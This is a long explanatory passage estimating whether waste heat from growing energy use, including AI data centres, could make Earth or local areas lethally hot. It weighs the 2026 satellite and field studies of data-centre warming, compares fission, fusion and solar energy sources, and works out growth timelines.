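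People could survive at high latitudes, but it would still get hot there. In one of Sherwood and Huber's simulations, which they treat as equivalent to about 10 °C of warming, yearly peak wet-bulb temperatures even in Siberia were higher than any in today's tropics. That would put parts of Siberia near the Penn State limit but still below 35 °C. The far north also has little good soil and few cities, so billions of people could not simply move there.

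The benchmark covers the worst six hours of the year, and the same places would be tolerable for much of the rest. Seasonal migration or a few weeks in a shelter could save many lives at 12 °C of global warming. A cellar would help only outside the tropics, because the ground a few metres down stays close to the yearly average air temperature. At that level of warming, that average would be around 35 °C in the lowland tropics but perhaps 25 °C in central Europe.

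### Air conditioning and shelters

An air conditioner moves heat from a room to the street and adds heat from the electricity it uses. In a dense city this makes the streets hotter for anyone without one. The effect on global temperature would be tiny. If eight billion people each ran a one-kilowatt machine day and night, they would use 8 TW, about 0.1% of the 7,100 TW that would warm the world by 12 °C. Losses at power stations could triple that, but an economy producing 7,100 TW of waste heat would still easily have enough energy to cool everyone.

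Sherwood and Huber doubted that air conditioning could save most of humanity. They argued that it would be too expensive for billions of people and for most livestock, and that it would not protect outdoor workers or wild nature. It would also confine people to their homes, where any power cut could kill them. The argument about cost assumes an economy like today's. Cost would matter less in a world with hundreds of times as much energy, unless people had no claim on that energy. Their survival would then depend on whether those in control chose to keep the air conditioning running.

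*Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* argues that using a single heat threshold in present-day forecasts can overstate the danger, because people already live in harsh climates with the help of technology. But that technology has to work every time it is needed, because at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, a power failure lasting one afternoon could kill most of a city's residents.

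### Crops and ecosystems

People may run out of food before the heat itself kills them. Crops and farm animals stay outdoors, and Sherwood and Huber cite work suggesting that a few degrees of warming would put tropical farming under unprecedented stress.

Ecosystems could also fail at lower temperatures than the human body does. In *Co-extinctions annihilate planetary life during extreme environmental change*, Strona and Bradshaw (2018) heated a large number of simulated Earths. When a species died out, the animals that depended on it starved, and these co-extinctions multiplied the direct losses by up to ten. About 6 °C of warming was enough to destroy most life on the simulated planets.

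That figure is weak evidence about the real Earth, because the species and food webs were invented. According to Sherwood and Huber, mammals survived the Paleogene, when the planet was perhaps 10 °C warmer than now, roughly 50 million years ago. But they had far longer to adapt than an industrial boom would allow, so the fossil record doesn't rule out a collapse either. *Coextinctions dominate future vertebrate losses from climate and land use change*, a later simulation, derived its food webs from data on real animals and also found that co-extinctions are a fundamental driver of mass extinctions. The evidence that co-extinctions drive mass extinctions is much stronger than the evidence for a threshold at 6 °C.

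### Mass death and extinction

The 12 °C benchmark concerns the places where most people live now. Without cooling or migration, that much warming could kill billions of people, but large areas would remain where a person could survive outdoors all year. Sherwood and Huber describe the effect of 10 °C of warming as "a likely near-halving of habitable land".

Heat alone could kill everyone without artificial cooling only if even the cool regions passed the limit. Where the wet-bulb temperature now peaks at 20 °C, the peak would have to rise by 15 °C. At Sherwood and Huber's ratio, that would take 20 °C of global warming, or somewhat less because cool regions warm faster than the tropics. The simple formula with climate feedbacks gives a required power of roughly 12,000 TW, about the lowest level at which three-dimensional models produce a runaway greenhouse.

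If energy use levels off between 7,100 and 12,000 TW, hundreds of millions of people might survive in the north and in the mountains. At 15% growth a year, energy use would rise from 7,100 to 12,000 TW in less than four years.

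## What is measured around data centres and cities today

Waste heat from a large data centre can warm the air just downwind by about 1 °C, and at times by 2 °C. Data centres release far too little heat to cause the warming that one widely reported satellite study claims for land up to 10 km away. By a rough calculation, a solid block of data centres 100 km across would have to release 5–16 TW to make its surroundings lethally hot, and even that would hardly change the global average temperature.

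### From one campus to the whole planet

A campus that uses 1 gigawatt (GW, a thousandth of a terawatt) on a site of 2 km² releases 500 W/m² of heat, about twice the sunlight that an average square metre of Earth absorbs. The same heat averages about 3 W/m² over a circle with a radius of 10 km (314 km²), and two millionths of a watt per square metre over the whole planet.

The warming depends on how much air passes over the site and carries the heat away. Suppose the heat mixes evenly into a stream of air w metres wide and h metres deep, moving at u metres per second. A cubic metre of air takes about 1,200 joules to warm by 1 °C, so a source of P watts warms the stream by:

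ΔT = P/(1,200 × w × h × u)

On a sunny day, rising air mixes heat through the lowest kilometre or more of the atmosphere. On a calm night, the air near the ground forms a shallow layer that hardly mixes with the air above. If the mixed layer is 1 km deep and a light breeze blows at 3 metres per second, the 1 GW campus would warm a stream of air 20 km wide by about 0.01 °C. At night, with a layer 200 metres deep and a wind of 2 metres per second, it would warm a stream of the same width by about 0.1 °C. Real depths and winds vary severalfold, so the formula gives only a rough estimate of the warming.

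### Heat from cities

Dense city centres release several hundred watts of waste heat per square metre, about as much as the 1 GW campus, but only over a few square kilometres. Sailor and Lu estimated in 2004 that for most cities, waste heat averaged over the whole urban area peaks at 30–60 W/m². Vehicles could supply up to 62% of this heat in summer, and as much as 300 W/m² above a motorway at rush hour. Researchers usually calculate such figures from fuel, electricity and traffic records, because an instrument above a street can't easily separate engine heat from the heat of sunlit tarmac.

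A city 20 km across that released 50 W/m² of waste heat would produce 20 GW in total. That would warm the air leaving the city by about 0.3 °C on a breezy day and 2 °C on a calm night, according to the formula.

Waste heat is one of several causes of the warming recorded in cities. Japan's infrastructure ministry, MLIT, puts the long-term rise in Tokyo's yearly average temperature at 3.3 °C per century. It attributes the city's extra warmth to waste heat, artificial ground cover and dense building. Global warming has also contributed to the rise.

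Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, reports that cities can be up to 12 °C warmer than the surrounding countryside, mainly because buildings and roads absorb sunlight. Higher temperatures in cities or around data centres are therefore poor evidence about waste heat unless someone has separated its effect from that of absorbed sunlight.

### Ground temperature and air temperature

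A satellite's thermal camera records infrared from whatever surface faces the sky, such as soil, leaves, roofs or tarmac, and scientists call the resulting measurement land surface temperature. A weather station measures air temperature, usually about two metres up and in the shade. On a sunny afternoon a dark roof can be tens of degrees hotter than the air above it, while a well-watered field stays close to air temperature because its plants evaporate water.

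A new building can change the surface temperature before any machines inside it are running. *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature Gap-Free* (2026) explains that cities replace vegetation with hard materials that reflect less sunlight and respond more slowly to heating and cooling. The paper is about filling gaps in satellite records, which arise where clouds hide the ground and the satellite records the temperature of the cloud top instead.

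A data centre's fans blow its waste heat into the air, and little of it reaches the ground. Satellites are therefore poor at detecting server heat, though they can easily detect when a roof has replaced a field. People nearby mainly feel the air temperature.

### The satellite dispute of 2026

In *The data heat island effect* (2026), Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues compared surface temperatures before and after data centres opened. They used satellite data from 2004 to 2024 on a 500-metre grid and left out sites in dense cities. Removing seasonal swings and faulty readings left 6,733 data points. For each site, they subtracted the average temperature of the previous five years from the temperature in the months around the opening.

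After a data centre opened, the surface around it was 2.07 °C warmer on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The team still found 1 °C of warming 4.5 km away and some effect as far as 10 km away. About 343 million people lived within that distance.

In *Scientists have found an alarming environmental impact of vast data centers*, Paddison (2026) reported for CNN that the sites were making life hotter for more than 340 million people. The preprint had not been peer reviewed at the time, and the claim goes beyond the evidence because the satellites did not measure air temperature. About 80% of the area within 10 km of a site is also more than 4.5 km away from it, where even the preprint's own figures give warming of less than 1 °C.

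Marinoni and colleagues did not compare their sites with similar places where nobody built a data centre. The warming faded with distance, which makes a general climate trend an unlikely cause. But new roads, substations and warehouses also cluster around data centres, and any warming they cause would also fade with distance.

Every site warmed, which is also odd. Ordinary weather makes some months cooler than the average of the previous five years, so among thousands of sites, many should have cooled. This suggests that the team's data processing may have produced part of the increase.

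The heat itself is also far too small to explain the recorded warming. Judge notes that the preprint calls its sites "AI hyperscalers", a name for very large data centres, though most were 10–20 megawatt (MW) facilities that predate the AI boom. Spread over a circle of 4.5 km radius, 20 MW averages 0.3 W/m². By the formula, this would warm a stream of air as wide as the circle by less than 0.01 °C, even on a calm night. Judge adds that operators fill a data centre with servers gradually, but the recorded warming appeared abruptly at the opening.

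The preprint also cites regional trends, such as an unusual rise of about 2 °C in the Spanish region of Aragón, which has become a hub for large data centres. A gigawatt of computing would add an average of 0.02 W/m² across Aragón's nearly 48,000 km², so server heat can't explain a trend across the region.

Critics attributed the warming to the buildings themselves. The writer Andy Masley considers it almost certain that the new building's surface accounts for all the measured warming, and that any other large building would have the same effect. Futurism's *Hot Commodity* points out that part of his analysis relied on feeding the preprint to the AI model Claude, but his argument about surfaces doesn't depend on that. David Smeulders, an energy researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, told IO+'s *AI data centers as a source of local warming* (2026) that the preprint seemed scientifically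 robust, but that either the computing or the loss of vegetation could be the cause.

In November 2026, a study in *Environmental Research Letters* tested the claim with control sites. Jiawei Jing, its lead author, works for the Makuhari Development Corporation. The journal's publisher describes the results in Harper (2026), in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*. Jing's team followed 12 data centres near Tokyo through 13 years of satellite images:

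- By day, a new data centre cooled the ground by 1.8–2.2 °C compared with the control sites, because its roof reflected more sunlight than the cropland or open field it had replaced.
- At night, when server heat should be easiest to see, the change directly over the buildings was negligible. Across clusters several kilometres wide, the warming stayed under 0.3 °C.
- In drier and more continental climates, the night-time warming appeared during construction, before anyone had plugged in a server.

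The team also calculated that the warming Marinoni and colleagues reported would require 6 to 43 times the heat the facilities can release.

The Tokyo evidence covers 12 sites, but the strongest analysis rests on one facility where construction and operation were clearly separate, according to Head Topics' *New Study Debunks Data Center Heat Island Theory Amid AI Expansion Debate*. Night-time warming across the cluster was about 0.20 °C and came mostly early in the night, which fits roofs and roads releasing heat absorbed from sunlight during the day.

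Jing's employer may also have an interest in the answer, since developers benefit when planners worry less about heat. The sites are in the Inzai and Tama clusters, according to Townhall's *Another False Claim About AI Data Centers Just Fell Apart* (2026). Residents of Inzai have gone to court over a data-centre project there, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s data centre boom faces growing revolt from urban residents* (2026). Judge's employer, the Uptime Institute, earns money by certifying data centres. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, and the energy calculation is easy to check independently. But it would be useful for researchers with no stake in building data centres to repeat the satellite comparison.

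Jing's results don't fully support the critics either. Judge argues that concrete roofs and car parks could account for the 2 °C of warming that Marinoni and colleagues reported, but Jing found that the roofs near Tokyo cooled the ground by about as much during the day. Both can be right, because whether a roof warms or cools the ground depends on the roof and on what it replaced. The 2 °C has not been fully explained, but waste heat is the least likely cause.

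### Air temperatures downwind in Phoenix

David Sailor, who co-wrote the 2004 estimates for cities, and two colleagues at Arizona State University measured air temperatures directly around four data centres in the Phoenix area. They mounted fast-response thermometers on cars and drove them upwind and downwind of the sites at the same time. The sites ranged from a 36 MW building to a 169 MW campus, all cooled mainly by air, according to the university's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). Their condensers blew out air 8–14 °C hotter than the surroundings.

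Question of Cities' *Data Center Waste Heat as an Emerging Urban Thermal Hazard* reports that air downwind of data centres was on average 0.7–0.9 °C warmer than air upwind, and at most 2.2 °C warmer. The warming was detectable up to about 500 metres from the edge of a site.

These numbers are physically plausible. If the 169 MW campus released all its heat into a stream of air 500 metres wide and 50 metres deep, with a wind of 3 metres per second, the air would warm by about 1.9 °C. Once the stream had doubled in both width and depth, the warming would fall to a quarter, about 0.5 °C. The plume should therefore fade within a short distance, as Sailor's team found.

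The sample is small. Rediff's *How Data Centres Contribute To Urban Heat Islands* (2026) quotes the paper as reporting five drives between June and October 2025 in one hot, dry city. Different ground cover could also explain some of the difference between the two sides of a site. Sailor expects measurements in other weather to show larger effects, which seems likely for calm nights, but he has not yet published the evidence.

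The Phoenix and Tokyo studies are compatible. Jing's team says the air could warm by up to 1 °C within a few hundred metres of concentrated vents in dry climates, which is close to Sailor's average. A plume like that would barely warm the ground, so a satellite could miss it. Neither study supports waste-heat warming 10 km away, 20 times as far as the Phoenix cars could detect it.

An extra degree on a hot evening still matters to people in Phoenix because they have to run their air conditioners harder.

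### A 16 GW campus in a Utah valley

Developers are now planning much larger sites. The proposed Stratos campus in Utah would use about 9 GW of electricity, more than twice what the whole state uses today, and would probably generate it on site from natural gas. Robert Davies, a physicist at Utah State University, estimates that generating this electricity would release another 7–8 GW of heat, for a total of about 16 GW (*‘So much worse than I even thought’*, The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026). Spread over the full 40,000-acre (162 km²) property, this heat would average about 100 W/m².

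The heat flux could be higher where the buildings stand. Dezeen's *First images of Gensler-designed 60-building data centre development in Utah revealed* describes a 7.5 GW development with 60 data centres on an initial 10,000 acres. The electricity alone would release about 185 W/m² of heat there, and generating it with gas on the same land would raise the total to about 330 W/m².

Davies predicts that the valley would warm by 5 °F (2.8 °C) during the day. The Salt Lake Tribune gives his upper figure for nighttime warming as 28 °F (15.6 °C), while FOX 13 gives 12 °F (6.7 °C). The Tribune describes the calculations as back-of-the-envelope, and Davies says he may be getting something wrong.

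The formula gives lower figures for most conditions. If the heat entered a stream of air as wide as the property (about 13 km), the air would warm by 0.35 °C on a breezy day and 2.6 °C on a calm night. Davies's daytime figure would need nearly stagnant air. At night, a layer only 100 metres deep moving at 1 metre per second would warm by about 10 °C, so the FOX 13 figure is possible in a sheltered valley. The Tribune's 15.6 °C is harder to reach, because that much heat at the ground would break up the shallow layer and mix it with the air above.

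Davies also compares the heat to 23 atomic bombs a day, which makes it sound worse than it is. At the planet's average rate of absorption, the same land takes in about 39 GW of sunlight, equivalent to more than 50 of those bombs a day. Local warming on this scale could dry out the valley and harm its wildlife, but the campus is far too small to make a region lethally hot.

### A lethal hotspot, by calculation

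No computing cluster is nearly large enough for its heat to kill people nearby, so the size needed can only be estimated by calculation. The example used here is a day when the air reaches 35 °C with a wet-bulb temperature of 27 °C, close to the most common yearly peak over land. Air-cooled machines would add heat but no moisture. By the survival limits that Vanos and colleagues calculated, a young woman resting in the shade could die after six hours if the machines warmed the air by about 15 °C, to about 50 °C. For a woman over 65, warming of about 10 °C would be enough.

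The formula gives the power needed to warm the air by 15 °C at the downwind edge of a square cluster. The ranges below assume a wind of 3 metres per second and a mixing depth of 1–3 km, because strong heating makes air rise and mix more deeply. The last column uses the rule that 600 TW eventually warms the planet by 1 °C.

| Width of the cluster | Heat flux | Total power | Global warming |
|---|---|---|---|
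| 10 km | 5,400–16,000 W/m² | 0.5–1.6 TW | less than 0.003 °C |
| 100 km | 540–1,600 W/m² | 5–16 TW | 0.01–0.03 °C |
| 300 km | 180–540 W/m² | 16–49 TW | 0.03–0.08 °C |

A larger cluster needs a lower heat flux because the air picks up heat for longer as it crosses. At the lower end of the range, a cluster 100 km wide would be equivalent to about 5,000 copies of the 1 GW, 2 km² campus with no gaps between them, and would use about a quarter of the energy humanity uses now. The 10 km cluster would cover roughly the area of Paris and use at least ten times as much electricity as all of today's data centres.

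A small fraction of the 7,100 TW that would warm the whole planet by 12 °C could therefore produce enough local heat to kill people. But the 100 km cluster would cover less than 0.01% of the world's land, and people could leave. Its operators would also struggle to cool the machines on the downwind side, where the air would be at 50 °C.

The true thresholds could be several times higher or lower. Hot air rising over the cluster would draw in cooler air from the sides, which the formula ignores, and this would raise the power needed to reach them. In a basin with little wind, less power would be needed. A proper estimate would require a regional weather model that includes the heat sources. Flanner's climate simulations included waste heat, but at much lower densities and on a coarser scale.

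### How far winds and water carry the heat

Wind dilutes the waste heat long before it can escape to space. The planet radiates only about 3.2 W/m² more for each degree of warming, so the air would need more than a month to lose most of its extra warmth. In that time, a wind of 3 metres per second would carry the air thousands of kilometres.

The lethal zone would be much smaller. If air left the cluster 15 °C warmer to a depth of 1 km, mixing that heat up to 3 km would cut the warming to 5 °C, which can happen within a sunny day. Mixing it through the full depth of the atmosphere would cut the warming to less than 2 °C, even without sideways spread. Dangerous heat might therefore extend some tens of kilometres downwind, or perhaps 100 km or more at night, when the air mixes less.

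Evaporating water would make the same amount of power less dangerous. In humid air, the survival limit for a young woman is a wet-bulb temperature of about 34 °C, 7 °C above the starting point. Raising the wet-bulb temperature by one degree takes about five times as much energy as raising the air temperature by one degree, so a cluster with cooling towers would need more than twice as much power to reach the limit as one that released only dry heat. But to get rid of 5.4 TW this way, the towers would have to evaporate about 2,250 cubic metres of water a second, roughly the whole flow of the Rhine near its mouth.

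Warming the whole Rhine by 10 °C would carry away only about 0.1 TW of heat, far less than evaporating it would, and would kill most of the fish.

The sea could absorb much more heat. A coastal current 50 km wide and 50 metres deep, moving at 0.2 metres per second, would absorb 5.4 TW while warming by about 2.6 °C. A cluster that pumped its heat into such a current could spare people nearby but harm marine life downstream. The sea would later pass the heat to the air over a much larger area.

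## Which energy sources could supply that much heat

Only nuclear energy, or power beamed from space, could realistically supply 21,500 TW of new heat for long enough to warm the planet by 12 °C. Burning fossil fuels at that rate would exhaust the world's proven reserves in about three weeks. Seawater contains enough uranium to sustain that rate for centuries in breeder reactors, and enough deuterium to sustain it for millions of years in fusion reactors. Only a few breeder reactors exist, and no fusion reactor has yet generated net electricity.

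### New heat and redirected sunlight

| Source | How much of its energy is new heat | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuel, fission and fusion | All | The fuel supply |
| Power beamed from space | All that reaches Earth | The size of the collectors |
| Solar panels on the ground | Only light that would otherwise have gone back to space | The sunlight that reaches the ground |
| Wind | Almost none | The roughly 1,000 TW that drives all the world's winds |
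| Hydropower and tides | Almost none | Less than 10 TW in total |
| Geothermal | Only heat taken faster than it leaks out naturally | Drilling, and how slowly rock conducts heat |

Wind and falling water carry energy that came from sunlight and would soon have turned into heat anyway. Balbi and Lingam leave open whether such sources could meet the needs of a society whose energy use kept growing exponentially. The limits in the table suggest they could not. Even if turbines could stop every wind on Earth, they would supply less than a twentieth of 21,500 TW.

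Whether geothermal energy adds heat to the surface depends on how fast plants extract it. *Waste Heat and Habitability* gives the heat from radioactive decay inside Earth as 0.074 W/m², or about 38 TW globally. This heat reaches the surface whether or not anyone uses it, so a plant that extracted heat no faster than it naturally rises would add none. Plants usually extract heat faster than it is replaced from below. The excess counts as new heat because it would otherwise have stayed underground for thousands of years or more.

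The top 10 km of rock beneath the continents holds roughly 5 × 10²⁶ joules more heat than it would at surface temperature, enough to supply 21,500 TW for centuries. But supplying that much power would mean drawing about 144 W/m² from beneath all the world's land, more than a thousand times the natural heat flow. Because rock conducts heat so poorly, this would require deep wells almost everywhere.

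Satellites that beam power down, or mirrors that reflect extra sunlight to the ground, would bring in energy that otherwise misses Earth. They would need no fuel, but supplying 21,500 TW would take about 16 million km² of perfectly efficient collectors, nearly the area of Russia, and anyone able to build them might prefer to keep the computers in space too.

### How much heat solar panels add

A solar panel adds heat only if it absorbs light that the surface beneath it would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam turn this into a formula. As before, S is the strength of sunlight and A is the fraction that the planet reflects. Panels cover a fraction f of the surface and reflect a fraction Aₛ of the light that falls on them. Averaged over the whole planet, the new heat is:

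Qₛ = (S/4) × f × (A − Aₛ)

The panels absorb:

P = (S/4) × f × (1 − Aₛ)

Dividing the first equation by the second gives the new heat for each joule that the panels absorb:

Qₛ/P = (A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ)

For perfectly black panels, Aₛ is zero and the ratio is A, or 0.3. For panels that reflect 10% of the light, it falls to 0.22. If the panels reflect more than the surface they replace, the ratio is negative and the panels cool the planet.

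This comparison understates the heat that solar power adds, because P counts all the absorbed light as useful energy. Balbi and Lingam acknowledge that this makes their figure for the added heat a lower bound. A typical panel today turns about a fifth of the light into electricity, so it absorbs five joules for each joule it delivers. By the formula, 1.5 of those five joules are new heat. A nuclear power station releases about three joules of new heat for each joule of electricity, so solar power adds about half as much.

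Solar panels would add the most heat if they were perfectly black and covered the whole planet. Earth would then absorb all 340 W/m² of sunlight instead of 238 W/m², a gain of 102 W/m², or 52,000 TW. Earth could not keep a stable climate with oceans under that much extra heat. Far less coverage would still be dangerous. By the formula, black panels on 14% of the planet, an area equal to nearly half its land, would add the 14 W/m² needed for 12 °C of warming.

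However, the formula overestimates how much heat panels on the ground could add, because it uses the reflectivity of the whole planet, and most of the reflected light bounces off clouds and air without reaching the ground. Land, sea and ice reflect only about 12 of the 102 W/m². Blackening the entire surface under today's clouds would therefore add about 6,000 TW and warm the planet by about 10 °C, slightly below the benchmark but far above the 6 °C at which serious danger begins.

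The amount of heat solar panels add depends heavily on where they are. The open sea is already nearly as dark as a panel, so floating panels would add little heat. The Sahara is bright and has few clouds. Covering all of it with black panels would generate about 460 TW of electricity, more than 20 times humanity's present energy use. It would also add roughly 600 TW of new heat, enough to warm the planet by about 1 °C. These heat and warming figures are only estimates based on reflected light. Balbi and Lingam note that studies have found both regional warming and regional cooling from solar panels, and that the effects of very large installations are uncertain.

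Today's panels could not deliver 21,500 TW of electricity even if they covered the whole planet, because they would average only about 37 watts per square metre. Covering all the land would yield about 5,500 TW. People would have nowhere to grow food long before panels covered all the land, so a solar-powered economy that grew without limit would be more likely to kill people through starvation than through heat.

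### How long each fuel would last

Warming the planet by 12 °C in three years takes about 2 × 10²⁴ joules (21,500 TW throughout). The table compares the world's fuels with that amount, in rounded figures. Reserves are what companies could extract profitably today, and resources include deposits that are too expensive to extract or that geologists only expect to find.

| Fuel | Energy released (joules) | Time it would last at 21,500 TW |
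|---|---|---|
| Known uranium on land, in ordinary reactors | 4 × 10²¹ | 2 days |
| Fossil fuel reserves | 4 × 10²² | 3 weeks |
| Fossil fuel resources | 5 × 10²³ | 9 months |
| Known uranium on land, in breeder reactors | 6.5 × 10²³ | 1 year |
| Lithium reserves on land, for deuterium–tritium fusion | 7 × 10²³ | 1 year |
| Uranium in seawater, in breeder reactors | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 540 years |
| Lithium in seawater, for deuterium–tritium fusion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 8,500 years |
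| Deuterium in seawater | 4 × 10³⁰ to 1.4 × 10³¹ | 5–21 million years |

At 7,100 TW, each fuel would last three times as long. Proven fossil reserves would then last about two months, but the planet would take more than 800 years to warm by 12 °C.

Burning all fossil fuel reserves in three weeks would directly warm the surface by only about 0.3 °C, while the carbon dioxide released would cause about 1.5 °C of warming that would last much longer.

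Uranium appears twice because the energy it yields depends heavily on the type of reactor. An ordinary reactor mainly splits uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. A breeder reactor converts the more common uranium-238 into plutonium and splits that too, which yields over 100 times as much energy from the same ore. Even in breeder reactors, the 8 million tonnes of uranium that geologists have identified on land would last only a year. The sea contains about 4.5 billion tonnes.

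The fusion figures depend on which reaction the reactor uses. The easiest reaction joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Tritium is radioactive and hardly occurs in nature, so a power plant would have to make it. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fusion Power*, neutrons from the reaction would strike a blanket of lithium about a metre thick around the core and turn the lithium into tritium, so the supply of lithium limits this kind of fusion. The table's figures are based on producing tritium only from lithium-6, the lighter and rarer form. A reactor that could also produce it from the common form would make the supply last up to ten times as long.

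Fusing deuterium with deuterium needs no lithium, and the available energy follows from three numbers:

1. Each cubic metre of seawater contains about 30 grams of deuterium, according to the World Nuclear Association. The oceans hold about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres of water, and so about 4 × 10¹⁶ kilograms of deuterium.
2. Each reaction between two deuterium nuclei releases 3–4 million electronvolts. This comes to about 9 × 10¹³ joules per kilogram, or 3,000 times as much as a kilogram of coal would release if it were 1,000 times heavier.
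3. The reaction produces tritium and helium-3, which can fuse with more deuterium. A reactor that burned these too would get about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram.

The total is between 1,000 and 4,000 times the energy needed to boil the oceans.

### Whether fission or fusion could do it

Used in breeder reactors, the known uranium on land would yield 16 times the energy of the world's fossil fuel reserves, a third of the energy needed to warm the planet by 12 °C in three years. A common objection in online discussions of boiling oceans is that fission could never boil them, because Earth's fissile fuel holds only about ten times as much energy as its fossil fuel reserves. That estimate is about right for known uranium on land.

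The uranium in seawater could supply enough heat to keep the planet lethally hot for centuries. It holds about 9,000 times as much energy as fossil fuel reserves, but only a tenth of the energy needed to boil the oceans.

Collecting enough uranium from seawater would be extremely difficult. A cubic metre of seawater contains only about 3 milligrams of uranium, so supplying 21,500 TW would require extracting all the uranium from 80 million cubic metres of water every second, more than 60 times the combined flow of the world's rivers. Deuterium is about 10,000 times more concentrated. Fusion plants that also burned the tritium and helium-3 produced by deuterium fusion could supply the same power from about 2,100 cubic metres of seawater a second, close to the flow of the Rhine near its mouth.

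Ordinary rock is another source of fission fuel. A tonne of average continental crust contains about 3 grams of uranium and 10 grams of thorium, which breeder reactors can also use. Together they could release about 10¹² joules, as much as burning 35 tonnes of coal. Producing 21,500 TW would take about 680 billion tonnes of rock a year, roughly seven times the mass of all the materials humanity now extracts. Boiling the oceans would take the rock in the top 9 metres of all the world's land. These figures assume that miners could recover every gram, so the real amounts would be larger. Fission could therefore supply the heat in principle, but only by processing much of the planet's surface.

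The claim that fusion could boil the oceans is correct as far as fuel is concerned, because less than 0.1% of the sea's deuterium would be enough. Some versions of the claim refer to fusing ordinary hydrogen, which is far more abundant but reacts much too slowly for any reactor that engineers know how to design.

Lethal waste heat would therefore require one of four energy sources. Three are deuterium-only fusion on a vast scale, breeder reactors with fuel from seawater or common rock, and enormous power stations in space. The fourth is deuterium–tritium fusion, whose operators would have to extract lithium from the sea or find several times today's reserves on land.

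### Where fusion stands in 2026

The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 laser beams at a target that holds a small capsule of deuterium and tritium. A shot on 7 April 2025 released a record 8.6 million joules from 2.08 million joules of laser light, a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). That is enough energy to heat about 24 litres of cold water to boiling point. The laboratory has since lowered the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 million joules as a precaution while it refurbishes worn equipment. It plans an upgrade to 2.6 million joules, which could produce more than 30 million joules of fusion energy per shot.

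The gain of 4.13 leaves out most of the energy needed to run the lasers. Pacific Fusion, a company building a test facility in New Mexico, uses a stricter measure called net facility gain, which requires the machine to produce more fusion energy than it initially stores. The company says nobody has demonstrated this and aims to do so by 2030.

Other projects hold the fuel in place with magnets so that it can burn for longer. The largest is ITER, an international reactor under construction in France. According to US ITER (2026), the American part of the project, the goal is to produce up to 500 megawatts of self-sustained fusion power for hundreds of seconds, which no fusion system has yet done. ITER (2024) schedules research to start in 2034 and deuterium–tritium operation in 2039, four years later than previously planned. The project was still working to that schedule in June, according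 to ITER (2026). In July, its engineers lowered the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core into place.

Private companies promise faster progress. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) writes for Commonwealth Fusion Systems that the company expects its SPARC reactor to be the second machine in the world to achieve net fusion energy. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) hopes to follow it in the early 2030s with a power plant called ARC, which would produce about 1.1 GW of fusion power and deliver 400 MW of electricity. Five peer-reviewed papers support the design but identify areas of physics that will remain uncertain until SPARC supplies data.

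Helion, another American company, plans to supply at least 50 megawatts from 2028. In February 2026 it reported measurable deuterium–tritium fusion, though without net energy, according to the World Nuclear Association. China intends to complete a reactor called BEST in 2027 and use it to demonstrate electricity generation. Company schedules deserve some scepticism, since fusion projects have often missed their target dates.

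Most of these machines are designed to fuse deuterium with tritium. Fusing deuterium alone would remove the lithium limit, but it requires much higher temperatures and remains a long-term hope. AI might make it possible sooner. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a system built on a language model took a hand-drawn sketch of a capsule and a plain-language request, ran thousands of simulations, and produced a new target design.

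Even a working power plant would produce only a tiny fraction of the 21,500 TW needed to reach lethal heat. Producing that much would take nearly 20 million plants the size of ARC, or one for every 8 km² of land on Earth.

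## How soon growth could reach lethal power

World energy use would have to double about 8.5 times to reach 7,100 TW and ten times to reach 21,500 TW. At 2025's growth rate of 1.7%, that would take 350 to 410 years. At 15% a year it would take 39 to 47 years, and a robot economy that doubled every year could reach those levels in about a decade. Published estimates range from a few decades to a thousand years, mostly because they assume different growth rates. There is little evidence that any of the faster rates would last long enough.

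### Counting the doublings

If power grows at a constant rate r from a starting value P₀, the time it takes to reach a power P is:

t = ln(P/P₀)/r

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Growing from 20 TW to 7,100 TW multiplies power by 355, and ln 355 is about 5.9. At 2.3% growth a year, r is 0.023, so t is 5.9 ÷ 0.023, or about 255 years. Power doubles every 0.69/r years, because ln 2 is about 0.69.

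The table gives the time to reach 7,100 TW and then 21,500 TW. The last column starts from data centres' electricity use in 2025, which is 17 to 19 doublings short of lethal power.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Starting from all energy use (20 TW) | Starting from data centres (0.055 TW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 69 years | 590–700 years | 1,180–1,290 years |
| 1.7% a year | 41 years | 350–410 years | 690–760 years |
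| 2.3% a year | 30 years | 255–300 years | 510–560 years |
| 15% a year | 4.6 years | 39–47 years | 78–86 years |
| Doubling every year | 1 year | 8.5–10 years | 17–19 years |

The formula compounds growth continuously. Compounding 15% once a year is slightly slower and adds about three years to the shorter times.

AI accounts for only part of the electricity that data centres use. If its share were a quarter, AI's power use would need two more doublings than that of data centres as a whole to reach the same level. Counting the heat lost at fossil-fuel power stations could reduce the number of doublings by about one and a half.

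The exact lethal power has little effect on how soon growth reaches it. The higher threshold is three times the lower one, but reaching it takes only 1.6 more doublings. The growth rate matters much more, because halving it doubles the time to reach either threshold.

These dates are for when power would reach each level. Warming would come later because the oceans absorb heat. It would reach 12 °C about six and a half years after power reached 7,100 TW if power grew 15% a year, and about two and a half years after if power doubled every year.

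Humanity used about 0.7 TW in 1800, according to the figures in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. Energy use has since grown roughly thirtyfold, which is nearly five doublings in more than two centuries. Reaching lethal waste heat would take almost twice that many doublings.

### Extrapolations before AI

In a passage that Balbi and Lingam quote, Budyko warned in 1969 that at the growth rate of his time, human heat would rival the energy coming from the Sun in less than two hundred years. He must have assumed growth of about 5% a year. Projecting today's 20 TW of human heat back to 1969 at the average growth rate since then gives about 6 TW, which would have to grow by about 5% a year to reach the 120,000 TW coming from the Sun in 200 years.

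Growth in world energy use then slowed, averaging 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024, according to Nachtrieb and Smith. At that rate, Budyko's 200 years become about 460. His physics was sound, but his estimate was too short because he assumed that the growth of the 1960s would continue.

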